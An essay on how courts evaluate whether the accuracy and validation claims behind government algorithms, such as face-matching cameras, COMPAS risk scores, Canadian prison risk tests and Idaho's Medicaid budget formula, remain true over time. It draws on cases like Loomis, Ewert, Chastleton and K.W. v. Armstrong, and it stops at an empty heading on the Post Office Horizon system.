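# Can courts assess whether the technical conditions justifying an AI deployment still hold?

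## What a court must decide when a deployment rests on technical conditions

Public bodies use software to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, to set the budget for a disabled person's care and to find wanted people in a crowd. Many of these uses are lawful only if certain factual claims about the system are true, such as that it is accurate enough or that no less intrusive method would work. These claims are technical conditions. When a person affected by the system disputes one, the case can go to a judge, who usually has no technical training and first sees the system months or years after officials approved it.

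In a hypothetical case, a city approves a face-matching camera in 2024 because tests showed that it wrongly flags no more than one passer-by in a thousand. By 2026, the supplier has updated the software several times, and the police have moved the camera from a shopping street to a railway station. A man whom it flagged by mistake sues. Who can show whether the camera still meets that limit? The 2024 tests don't settle this, because they covered an older version of the software in a different place. The supplier may have newer test results and a commercial reason to keep them private. The police have the alerts but perhaps no record of which ones were wrong, and the man has evidence only of his own case.

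### Three complaints that sound alike

The man might mean that the figure was wrong from the start because somebody ran the test badly, that it was right in 2024 but no longer is, or that nobody at the city has checked, whether or not it is still right. Courts often treat these as the same complaint, but an authority can take care and still rely on a claim that later turns out to be false, or take no care and rely on one that happens to be true.

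Each complaint needs its own evidence. To show that the figure was wrong in 2024, he needs the data and method of the old test. To show that it is wrong today, somebody has to measure the current version in its current location. The evidence of whether the city checked is mostly in emails, minutes and contracts, which judges are used to reading. The consequences also differ. If the condition was false at approval, the court may void the approval from the beginning, along with decisions made under it. If the condition lapsed later, the judge must determine when. If nobody checked, the court will probably order the city to do so, and the camera may come back unchanged.

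A court can also decide for the person affected without finding out how well the software works. Katyal (2026), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. The district court agreed with her because the vendor had disclosed nothing about the algorithm's factors and had given no individual reason for the result. That reasoning does not address whether $72,000 was a sensible estimate of her needs.

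### The same software in a different crowd

An update can cause a condition to fail, but a condition can also fail when the software hasn't changed. Suppose the camera scans 100,000 faces in a day and 20 of them belong to people the police are looking for. The software scores each face for similarity to the photographs on a watchlist and raises an alert when the score is above a set threshold. At the chosen threshold, it catches 90% of the people sought and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else (false positives). That makes 18 correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones (99,980 × 0.001), so roughly 15% of the alerts are correct.

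On another day only 5 sought people pass. Now 4 or 5 alerts are right, and about 100 are still wrong, because the rest of the crowd has hardly changed. The share of right alerts drops to about 4%. Both figures from the test, the 90% and the 1 in 1,000, are as true as they ever were. What has moved is the base rate, meaning the proportion of sought people in the crowd. Write *p* for the base rate, *s* for the share of sought people caught and *f* for the false positive rate, and

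share of alerts that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is 0.0002 or 0.00005, false positives far outnumber correct alerts. The same camera would therefore pass every retest if a city's condition were "wrongly flags at most 1 in 1,000", but would have increasing difficulty meeting the condition "a useful share of alerts is right".

The police could raise the threshold. Say that a stricter setting catches only 70% of the sought people but wrongly flags just 1 in 10,000 of the others:

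| Sought people among 100,000 | Threshold | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | original | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 5 | original | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 20 | stricter | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 5 | stricter | 3.5 | 10 | 26% |

With 20 sought people in the crowd, the stricter setting wrongly flags 90 fewer passers-by but misses four more of the sought people. An engineer can fill in the table, but choosing a row is a decision about policing and liberty, and someone has to take responsibility for it.

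Day-to-day use reveals only some of a facial recognition system's errors. Officers who stop people soon learn which alerts were wrong, but not which sought people went past without an alert. If officers record the outcomes of their stops, that log can support or undermine a claim about false alerts. Checking the 90% figure requires a separate test in which known faces pass the camera. In litigation over live facial recognition, a claimant's expert might sensibly ask for the log before the source code.

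### What kind of hearing it is

How far a judge can examine the technical conditions depends heavily on procedure. In a full trial, such as a claim for damages, the parties call and cross-examine witnesses, and the court makes its own findings of fact. Judicial review is narrower, because the court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well, and works mostly from documents. In the United States, those are often only the administrative record, meaning the documents the body had before it when it decided.

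The record rule reasonably stops judges from second-guessing officials with hindsight, but it also excludes evidence of how the camera performs now. The record of a 2024 approval contains tests from 2024, so a judge who keeps strictly to it can assess only whether the approval was sound at the time. The claimant does better to challenge a later decision, such as a renewal or a refusal to reconsider, because its record will contain newer documents.

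The court must also decide who bears the burden of proof, and therefore who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. This matters a great deal when one side holds all the data. If the man must prove that the false positive rate has risen, the city can win by not measuring it, but the city would lose by not measuring if it had to prove that the rate still holds.

A court defers when it gives weight to another body's judgment instead of forming its own. A judge who defers on accuracy may ask only whether the city had some reasonable basis for its figure. Katyal lists deference to decision-makers as one reason people singled out by an algorithm find it hard to bring a claim at all.

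Where a measure limits a right, courts in Europe and Canada, among others, apply a proportionality test. They ask whether the measure is suitable for its aim, whether it is necessary, and whether it strikes a fair balance between its benefits and the harm it does. Each answer depends on technical facts. A camera that finds almost nobody isn't suitable, and it isn't necessary if officers with printed photographs would do as well. Judging the balance requires figures like those in the table above. A judge applying the test therefore has to consider the numbers, though she may end up taking them from the authority she is supposed to be checking.

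### Where judges get technical help

Most technical knowledge reaches a court through experts whom the parties choose and pay. American federal judges decide whether to admit this testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since December 2023 the rule has expressly required the side offering the expert to show this. For AI, it isn't even clear who the right expert is. *AI for Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt 2021) lists the software engineer, the design engineer, the data engineer and the company's chief executive as candidates to testify on accuracy. Most of those people work for the developer, so a challenger has to hire an outsider who has never seen the system from the inside.

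A judge can also appoint a neutral expert. Rule 706 allows this in US federal courts, and the parties may cross-examine the expert like any other witness, but American judges seldom use the power. English courts can also use a technical assessor, a specialist who advises the judge but does not decide the case. Judges have long relied on experienced mariners in this role in disputes over collisions at sea. Under the English civil rules, the parties receive any report the assessor writes but cannot question the assessor. Using an assessor probably gives the judge a better grasp of the subject, but it also gives the assessor influence that nobody can test in open court.

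Any expert's testimony concerns one version of a system at one time. Baker and colleagues point out that many machine-learning systems keep adjusting as they process new data, so courts may have to reconsider the same application even when there is precedent for admitting its output as evidence. Ruling a deployment lawful is a bigger step than admitting an output as evidence, but it raises the same difficulty, which is arguably worse when the deployment runs every day.

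American rule-makers have tried to address at least the evidence side. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) explains that their proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers AI output that amounts to an expert opinion. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft and recommended no action on it for now. The committee above it sent the rule back for further study in June, according to the timeline in Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law reports that the rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Until then, judges will work with rules that were not written with AI in mind.

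### Laws that lapse with their facts

The idea that a permission can expire because circumstances have changed long predates software. In October 1919 Congress regulated rents in Washington, where war work had suddenly brought in many people. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law as an emergency measure in *Block v. Hirsh* (1921) and held that it was not for courts to judge whether the means were wise. Congress extended the law, then did so again in May 1922, when it declared that the emergency still existed. That August the city's Rent Commission cut the rents in the Chastleton apartment house, and the new owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over.

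In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court let landlords proceed with a challenge to rent control in Washington, D.C. Justice Holmes wrote that a law that depends on a state of facts "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change", even if it was valid when passed. He said courts should respect Congress's declarations about present facts unless they can see an obvious mistake, but that a declaration about the future was "no more than prophecy". As precedent, he cited a gas tariff that the Court had upheld for earlier years and then struck down for 1918 and 1919.

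Holmes's handling of the facts is more relevant to the camera than the maxim is. Everybody in Washington knew that the government needed fewer new staff, and an affidavit described a good deal of building. Holmes wrote that if the only question were whether the law was in force that day, the justices would have to say it had ceased to operate. But the commission's order reached back to March 1922, so they needed to know the state of the city at particular past dates, and they sent that question to the trial court. With software, I expect that present conditions will often be harder to establish than past ones, because the old test is on file but a judge can't observe the current false positive rate in daily life.

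Justice Brandeis would have decided the case without that inquiry. He considered the order void against the new owners, regardless of housing market conditions, because the commission had never notified the mortgage holder through whom they took their title. A court reviewing the camera could likewise rest its decision on a procedural defect, such as a missed consultation or an unsigned assessment, without ruling on the camera's accuracy.

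In *United States v. Carolene Products Co* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the prosecution of a company for shipping "Milnut", skimmed milk with coconut oil in place of the milk fat, in breach of a 1923 Act that declared such products injurious to health. Justice Stone repeated the rule from *Chastleton* that a challenger may attack a law by showing that the facts behind it "have ceased to exist", but he made the rule hard to use. Courts presume that facts supporting an ordinary economic regulation exist, so the challenger must show otherwise. The judge may ask only whether any known or reasonably assumed facts support the law. If the point is "at least debatable", Congress's choice stands, and no court may weigh the evidence for itself to replace that choice.

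The man with the wrong alert would almost certainly lose under that standard. But the standard is for statutes, and a police force that approves a product doesn't have Congress's standing, so courts need not apply the presumption as strongly. Stone also suggested in a footnote that courts might look harder at laws that reflect prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities". Katyal argues that AI systems call for similar review, because developers often train them on data in which minorities are missing or misrepresented. If judges accepted that, they could give an authority less benefit of the doubt when a system's errors fall mainly on one group.

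The question of stale facts arose again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Its formula covered those that had used a literacy test or similar device in 1964 and where fewer than half of voters had registered or turned out that year. Congress meant the requirement to last five years, but it later added data from 1968 and 1972 to the formula, and in 2006 it renewed the requirement for another 25 years.

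The justices struck the formula down by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that it had made sense in 1965 but no longer fitted "current conditions", because Congress had since banned the tests everywhere and the racial gap in turnout had closed. Congress had gathered more than 15,000 pages of evidence before the renewal, but Roberts replied that this record "played no role" in shaping the formula, which Congress had simply re-enacted. This is a demanding standard for checking, and an authority that commissions new tests of its camera and then renews the old approval without using them would be open to the same objection.

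Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the real issue was who decides whether the law is still justified, and that the Constitution gives this job to Congress. Congress had set dates for reviewing the law, as EU courts now require some authorities to do. She also objected to requiring fresh evidence of discrimination as bad as the old, because opponents could say the law was no longer needed if it had worked and the evidence had shrunk, or that it had failed if the evidence was still plentiful. She wrote that dropping federal approval because it was working was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm "because you are not getting wet". Roberts replied that if deterrence can always explain a clean record, no court could ever find the law out of date.

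Any effective safeguard can look unnecessary. A filter that blocks misuse makes misuse rare, and that rarity then looks like a reason to switch the filter off. Ginsburg's dissent answers this better by counting what the safeguard stopped than by its umbrella analogy. Between 1982 and 2006, federal objections blocked over 700 voting changes as discriminatory, and officials altered or withdrew more than 800 others. Such counts can fall, so they give a court some way of telling when the threat has passed.

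In April 2026, the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* again relied on changed conditions, this time to revise the Court's own 1986 test for challenges to electoral maps that weaken minority votes. One technical change it cited was that experts can now generate millions of possible maps by computer. The majority reasoned that challengers can therefore easily find a map that meets all the state's legitimate goals with greater racial balance, if one exists. Challengers must now produce such a map without using race to draw it. As the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) recounts, Justice Kagan objected in dissent that challengers would in effect have to prove a race-based motive, which she called "nearly impossible".

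## Risk scores in sentencing and prison: State v. Loomis and Ewert v. Canada

In 2016 and 2018, the top courts of Wisconsin and Canada ruled on tools that predict reoffending. In both cases, nobody had completed a validation, a test of whether the tool predicts what it is supposed to for the people being scored. The Wisconsin court let sentencing judges keep using the scores with written warnings, while the Canadian court declared that the prison service had broken the law.

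### What Eric Loomis could check

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

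In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that using the score at sentencing denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him and took his sex into account.

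In response to the secrecy objection, the court said that Loomis could see the scores and the 21 questions and answers behind them, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times), so he could correct any wrong entry and had seen everything the judge saw. But he had no way to learn how much 12 arrests added to his score. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it counted as a risk factor, while the state said the software only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that using sex made the tool more accurate, but it didn't establish which account was true.

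The evidence on accuracy was mixed. A New York study had found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, and a 2010 study for the same department then found that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale didn't. The justices wrote in a footnote that they were "not in a position to evaluate" this research. Loomis also couldn't ask them to exclude the score as unreliable science, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. Baker and colleagues distinguish judges who act as gatekeepers for AI evidence from judges who are themselves consumers of AI. A sentencing judge reading a COMPAS report is a consumer, and no gatekeeper screens the report first.

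Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but criticized how the court had reached it. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. They had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Northpointe had an obvious financial interest, but the majority cited the company's user guide anyway. She also mentioned a 2014 study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted as well as COMPAS. If that result holds generally, the secret formula added little accuracy beyond what those four facts provide.

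### One factor, with five warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to keep separate for a defendant like Loomis, because a judge who thinks he is too dangerous for supervision will usually send him to prison. Using the score to assess whether he can be supervised safely, which is permitted, therefore helps decide whether he goes to prison, which is forbidden.

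Any background report that contains a COMPAS score must now carry these warnings:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs its factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as high-risk.
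- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and re-norming as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for prison officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

For its warning about minorities, the ruling cited an investigation that ProPublica had published in May 2016, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) noted. The reporters examined records of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis and argued that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

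Both can be true. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 reoffend in the first and 300 in the second. In each group, the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it makes 300 right flags and 200 wrong ones, so it wrongly flags 40% of the people who don't reoffend. In the second, it makes 180 right flags and 120 wrong ones, so it wrongly flags 17%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools, that a model generally can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once unless the groups reoffend at the same rate. A court that requires a "fair" tool therefore has to say which measure it means, and the Wisconsin justices didn't specify one.

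A judge who reads the warnings and sees an 8 for a black defendant also learns only that some studies have raised questions, not whether to treat the 8 as a 7, treat it as a 4 or ignore it. Judges also face some temptation to accept the number as it stands. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, describes risk assessments as a potential solution to judges' anxiety about predicting who will reoffend. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would give an appeal court something to review, but trial judges would have to do what their own supreme court had just said it couldn't do.

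The defense of the ruling is that sentencing judges keep their discretion. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expected its own staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to exercise the same independence. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if it had never mentioned the tool, which made the case a weak one for finding harm. Still, nobody can test the judge's later assurance about his own reasoning, and at sentencing he had listed the risk assessment among his reasons. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limit by writing that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, though a transcript would rarely show which a judge had done.

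### Who was supposed to re-norm COMPAS?

A COMPAS score ranks a defendant against a comparison group, called the norm group. A score of 8 means the defendant scored higher than roughly 70% of that group. If Wisconsin's defendants have longer criminal records than the national sample, too many of them will score 8 or more, and the score will overstate how unusual each one is. Re-norming means recalculating the rankings from current, local data. Researchers also have to check whether people who score 8 still reoffend as often as they used to, since that rate can fall if police make fewer arrests or a treatment program works well. This takes years because they have to wait to see who reoffends.

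The Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote that "jurisdictions" using such tools must make sure they can maintain them and monitor their accuracy. But it named no agency, set no deadline, and gave no level of accuracy below which judges must stop using the scores. The Department of Corrections, which had chosen COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, was the obvious agency to do this work, but it wasn't ordered to test anything. The court asked only that the warnings be kept up to date, and said that the warning about the missing Wisconsin study could change if someone carried one out.

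That arrangement gives nobody much reason to conduct the study. Without it, judges can still consider the scores, and the report only has to include one more sentence of warning. If the study were unfavorable, the department might lose its tool.

### Jeffrey Ewert's five tests

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In April 2000 he began filing complaints that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, was scoring him with tests developed on mostly non-Indigenous people. By the time he reached the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), he was challenging five of them:

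| Instrument | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) | Psychopathy, and in practice also the risk of reoffending |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG) | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Static-99 | Probability of sexual and violent reoffending |
| Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender (VRS-SO) | Risk of sexual reoffending, for use in treatment |

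Officials had weighed results from some of these tests when they set his security level, refused him escorted trips outside and considered whether to recommend parole.

In response to Ewert's complaints, the prison service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners. It said it would get an outside opinion but never did. In 2005 it closed the complaint because it was reviewing its tools. Federal judges dismissed his first court challenge in 2007 and his appeal in 2008, partly because this review was under way. When his second case came to trial in 2015, there was no evidence that anyone had finished the review.

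At Ewert's trial, unlike in Loomis's case, the judge heard experts from both sides and made findings about the tools. Stephen Hart, a psychology professor called by Ewert, testified that the five tests probably worked differently to some degree for Indigenous people. There were established methods for checking this, but nobody had completed the research for these tools. Hart couldn't say how large the bias was, and thought it might be slight and tolerable or profound and intolerable. Marnie Rice, a psychologist called by the government, testified that the tests were valid and free of cultural bias. The judge preferred Hart's evidence. He found that the service had known of the concern since 2000 and had done no research on these tools, although it had studied others and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. He barred the service from using the test results on Ewert until he made a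 final order.

An appeal court reversed the trial judge in 2016, holding that Ewert had to prove that the tests gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous prisoners. The prison service could then win by not measuring how accurate the tests were for these prisoners, much as the city could in the camera case.

### A duty to find out

Seven of the nine Supreme Court justices disagreed with the appeal court. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. Justice Wagner wrote that Ewert therefore had to prove only that the service hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the scores were right, not that they were wrong. The service's history of inaction was enough to prove this.

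The government argued that the duty covered only record-keeping, so a correctly copied test score would satisfy it. It also said that "accurate" was the wrong word for statistical scores, which only predict more or less well. Wagner answered that, in that case, the service must take steps to rely on scores that predict well. Both sides' experts had treated accuracy as measurable, and the government had praised the tests for being objective. He added that a biased test could also underestimate risk and endanger the public. A separate provision, which requires the service to respond to the needs of Indigenous prisoners, strengthened his conclusion.

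Justices Rowe and Côté dissented on this point. They read the duty as covering facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, and the correct recording of test scores. They didn't think Parliament had meant it to require the service to do research. They also thought Ewert should have sought judicial review of particular decisions, where judges normally defer to officials. Their reading of the statute is tidy, but it would let the service meet its duty by recording scores correctly even if the scores were meaningless.

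All nine justices rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. To show that using the tests was arbitrary, he had to prove that it had no rational connection to predicting risk, and Hart's evidence didn't go that far. His equality claim failed because nobody had shown that the tests overestimated the risk from Indigenous prisoners. Despite reaching different results, the courts in *Loomis* and *Ewert* both refused to treat doubt about accuracy as a violation of constitutional rights. Ewert won because a statute made checking the tests' accuracy a duty in itself. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal similarly relied on a statutory duty in *Bridges* to fault a police force for failing to investigate possible bias in its facial recognition software.

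The Supreme Court of Canada granted only a declaration, a formal statement that the service had broken the law. This did not overturn any decision about Ewert's security level or parole. The court also didn't restore the trial judge's ban, because he had based it partly on the constitutional claim that failed, and nobody had argued before the justices about which orders the statutory breach alone could support. Ewert was free to start another case. Even a declaration was exceptional, since prisoners are normally expected to use the complaints procedure, but Wagner granted it because Ewert had already tried that for years. Wagner wrote, without setting a deadline, that if the service wanted to keep the tools, it must at least research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and then perhaps modify or drop them.

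### What anyone tested afterwards

The most direct answer came from outside the prison service. Lee, Hanson and Blais compared 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white people with a history of sexual crimes, using five Canadian samples. The Static-99R, a revised version of one of Ewert's five tests, predicted new sexual offenses about equally well for both groups. A related test, the Static-2002R, predicted them only for white people. Public Safety Canada's summary of the study, *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, concludes that there is now enough evidence to justify using the Static-99R with Indigenous people, but not the Static-2002R. Hanson helped create both tests, so he had some stake in the outcome, though the study's findings on the Static-2002R were unfavorable.

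Eight of the Static-2002R's 14 items come from the Static-99R. An expert reading both questionnaires could easily have expected them to pass or fail together, which is a good reason to test each tool instead of reasoning from its contents. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which the VRS-SO predicted sexual reoffending for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people, so two of Ewert's five tests have favorable evidence.

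The prison service has validated some of its own tools, but not the ones Ewert challenged. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* reports that the scale, which helps set a new prisoner's security level, still has predictive validity for Indigenous men. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders* reports the same result for Indigenous women. Neither paper is dated, so they may predate the judgment. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Criminal Risk Index Validation for Indigenous and Non-Indigenous Men* (2023) concerns an index built from 38 facts about a prisoner's criminal history.

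Predictive validity means only that people with higher scores tend to do worse, which can be true even if the tool is less accurate for one group or the cut-off for maximum security is too low. Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don’t Know About Risk Assessment* says that higher average scores among Indigenous offenders aren't in themselves a sign of bias, and that the main issue is whether the scores predict less accurately for them.

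Canada's prison ombudsman, the Correctional Investigator, wasn't satisfied. In recommendations reproduced by Indigenous Watchdog, it asked the service to respond publicly to the judgment in 2019–20 and to hire independent experts to test all its existing tools on Indigenous prisoners. The Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) still assessed the service's "(in)actions" six years after the ruling.

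Two Indigenous women, Martha Kahnapace and Aileen Michel, tried to bring a class action over the Custody Rating Scale, which they said put Indigenous women in higher security than they warranted. In *Kahnapace v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2023), the Federal Court refused to let the case proceed as a class action. Wardens decide each prisoner's security level using many pieces of information, so proving the scale inaccurate wouldn't show that any particular woman was in the wrong prison. The judge therefore didn't decide whether the scale predicted well. In *Michel v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025), the Federal Court of Appeal agreed that the women's equality claim lacked the necessary facts, but gave Michel one chance to rewrite it and apply again on the same evidence.

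Loomis had faced much the same obstacle. When an official weighs a score alongside other factors, a court can uphold the decision or dismiss the claim without asking whether the score is any good. The more factors the official weighs, the harder it is to show that the tool changed any one decision, even if it pushes thousands of decisions slightly in one direction.

### How well the tools predict

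Researchers usually grade these tools by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools used before trial, including COMPAS, and 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies of tools used in sentencing. At 0.7, a tool ranks such a pair correctly seven times out of ten, which is better than chance but weak grounds for keeping somebody in prison.

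The AUC also can't resolve the Wisconsin court's concern about changing populations. If reoffending fell by half at every score, the tool would rank people as well as before and its AUC could stay the same, but every estimate of a person's risk would be twice as high as it should be. To catch this error, researchers must check calibration by comparing predicted rates of reoffending with actual rates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies report calibration.

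Studies usually measure outcomes by counting new arrests or convictions, which depend on where police look as well as on who commits crimes. They also can't observe what prisoners would have done if released, so they miss a tool's errors about people who stay in prison because of their scores. The review concludes that the evidence can't establish which tools predict best, or how any of them would perform outside the place where researchers studied it. A court that accepts a validation from another state therefore takes a larger risk than the word "validated" implies.

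Unaided judges aren't obviously safer. In one study the review describes, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk, mostly of missing court, nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. However, a 2025 study found that recommendations from a widely used pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, produced more false positives than judges did on their own.

The first randomized field trial of such advice used the same tool and covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, yet their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who hadn't seen them. This offers some support for the Wisconsin court's trust in judicial discretion, since the judges evidently weren't just copying the tool's recommendations, but it's unclear what the tool contributed. Another 2025 study, of 62 judges, found that some did better than the algorithm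 when they overruled it, while others did worse. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though having such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

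## Two cases that tested the software itself: Idaho's care budgets and the Post Office's Horizon system

Eric Loomis never learned how COMPAS weighed his answers, but in two other cases the people affected got to see how the software worked. Disabled adults in Idaho obtained the formula behind their care budgets, and British subpostmasters obtained the engineers' records of faults in the Post Office's accounting system. Both groups won, but the Idaho ruling took four years of litigation, and subpostmasters had been complaining for nearly twenty years by the time of the English judgment.

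### How Idaho priced a need

Medicaid, the American public health program for people on low incomes, lets states pay for home care for people who would otherwise qualify for institutional care. Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare ran such a program for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities and used software to set each person's yearly budget. In July 2011, it sent out notices of budget cuts. The plaintiffs alleged in their complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, that the cuts were as large as 42% and that the method was secret.

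Judge Lynn Winmill described the calculation in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the main ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form of about six pages, noting for example whether they used the toilet independently or needed supervision, assistance or total support. The software began with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer:

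budget = constant + adjustment for answer 1 + adjustment for answer 2 + …

For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant was $24,476.75. Her age took off $3,190.68 and her living situation added $8,881.87, making $30,167.94 before the remaining answers were counted. Anyone with the list of adjustments could redo this sum by hand. To check whether $3,190.68 was the right amount to take off, the plaintiffs needed the records the department had used to derive it.

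The plaintiffs got access in stages. An early injunction required the department to restore the old budgets and barred it from cutting them again until it let participants copy specified documents behind the calculations. Their lawyers also questioned the department's research analyst, Derrick Snow, under oath. A partial settlement then gave participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the state's budget-setting methods, models and tools.

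### From 3,512 records to 733

The department had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. In 643 of the rest, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the department's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that showed a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them. Nobody worked out why at the time, but a later analysis found that the missing data were answers from the needs assessments.

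Only 733 of the 3,512 records in the original sample were used, so 79% went unused, not 66% as the ruling states. The court seems to have calculated its figure from the roughly 2,200 records left after the first round of exclusions. The error favored the state but did not change the result.

Snow replied that 733 records were still enough to be statistically significant. That could well be true of a random sample, but Snow had found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, apparently because it was changing its record-keeping at the time. If people there had different needs or costs, the gap would skew the formula for everyone's budget, and collecting more records with the same gap wouldn't help. Winmill reasoned more simply that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control.

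One department official estimated that the tool might set too low a budget for about 15% of participants, and Snow put the figure at up to 10%. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill answered that hundreds of people could still have too little. Staff used to review the tool's figures by hand, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. That figure is weaker evidence against the tool if mainly people with low budgets asked for a review. The department had since abolished these reviews. It also knew that it should recalculate the formula every year but hadn't, and it had never counted how many people received too little.

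### A ruling without a repair

Winmill decided these points in March 2016 on documents and sworn testimony, without a trial, which was possible largely because the damaging facts came from the state's own staff. He held that the tool's unreliability violated due process by arbitrarily depriving people of benefits they were entitled to. The Wisconsin justices had allowed the use of COMPAS with a warning despite similar doubts, but COMPAS was one factor among several, while the Idaho figure capped what a person could spend. Officials could raise the cap only if "health and safety" required more money, and nobody had defined that phrase.

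Winmill was also firmer about secrecy. Part of each budget depended on a copyrighted booklet in which assessors scored a person's abilities. Participants could look at specific questions and answers but couldn't copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher feared losing sales, but Winmill held that the risk of error outweighed that interest. He suggested releasing only the relevant pages, under an order limiting their use.

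The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the formula, and Winmill did not resolve the dispute because that would have required another hearing. He gave the department 90 days to file a plan, prepared with the plaintiffs' lawyers, for improving the tool and testing it regularly. "The Court is not requiring perfection here," he wrote, without saying how many inadequate budgets would be acceptable. A program manager had testified that the department always intended to test the tool but had received legal advice to stop during the case. The advice is understandable, since a bad result would have become evidence, but it meant that the lawsuit over the lack of testing delayed testing further.

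The parties then agreed to have an outside consultant help design a new tool. Winmill noted in an order on that settlement, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, that the work "might take two years". Participants gained some things sooner. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* lists a written health-and-safety standard, copies of the scoring booklet and clearer notices among the terms. But the parties were still in litigation in 2023, as the same court's *K.W. by D.W. v. Armstrong* (2023) shows, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outsider who helps a judge manage a case, to speed things up. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the plaintiffs, says on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state still hadn't put a fair system in place.

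### Fifteen questions about Horizon

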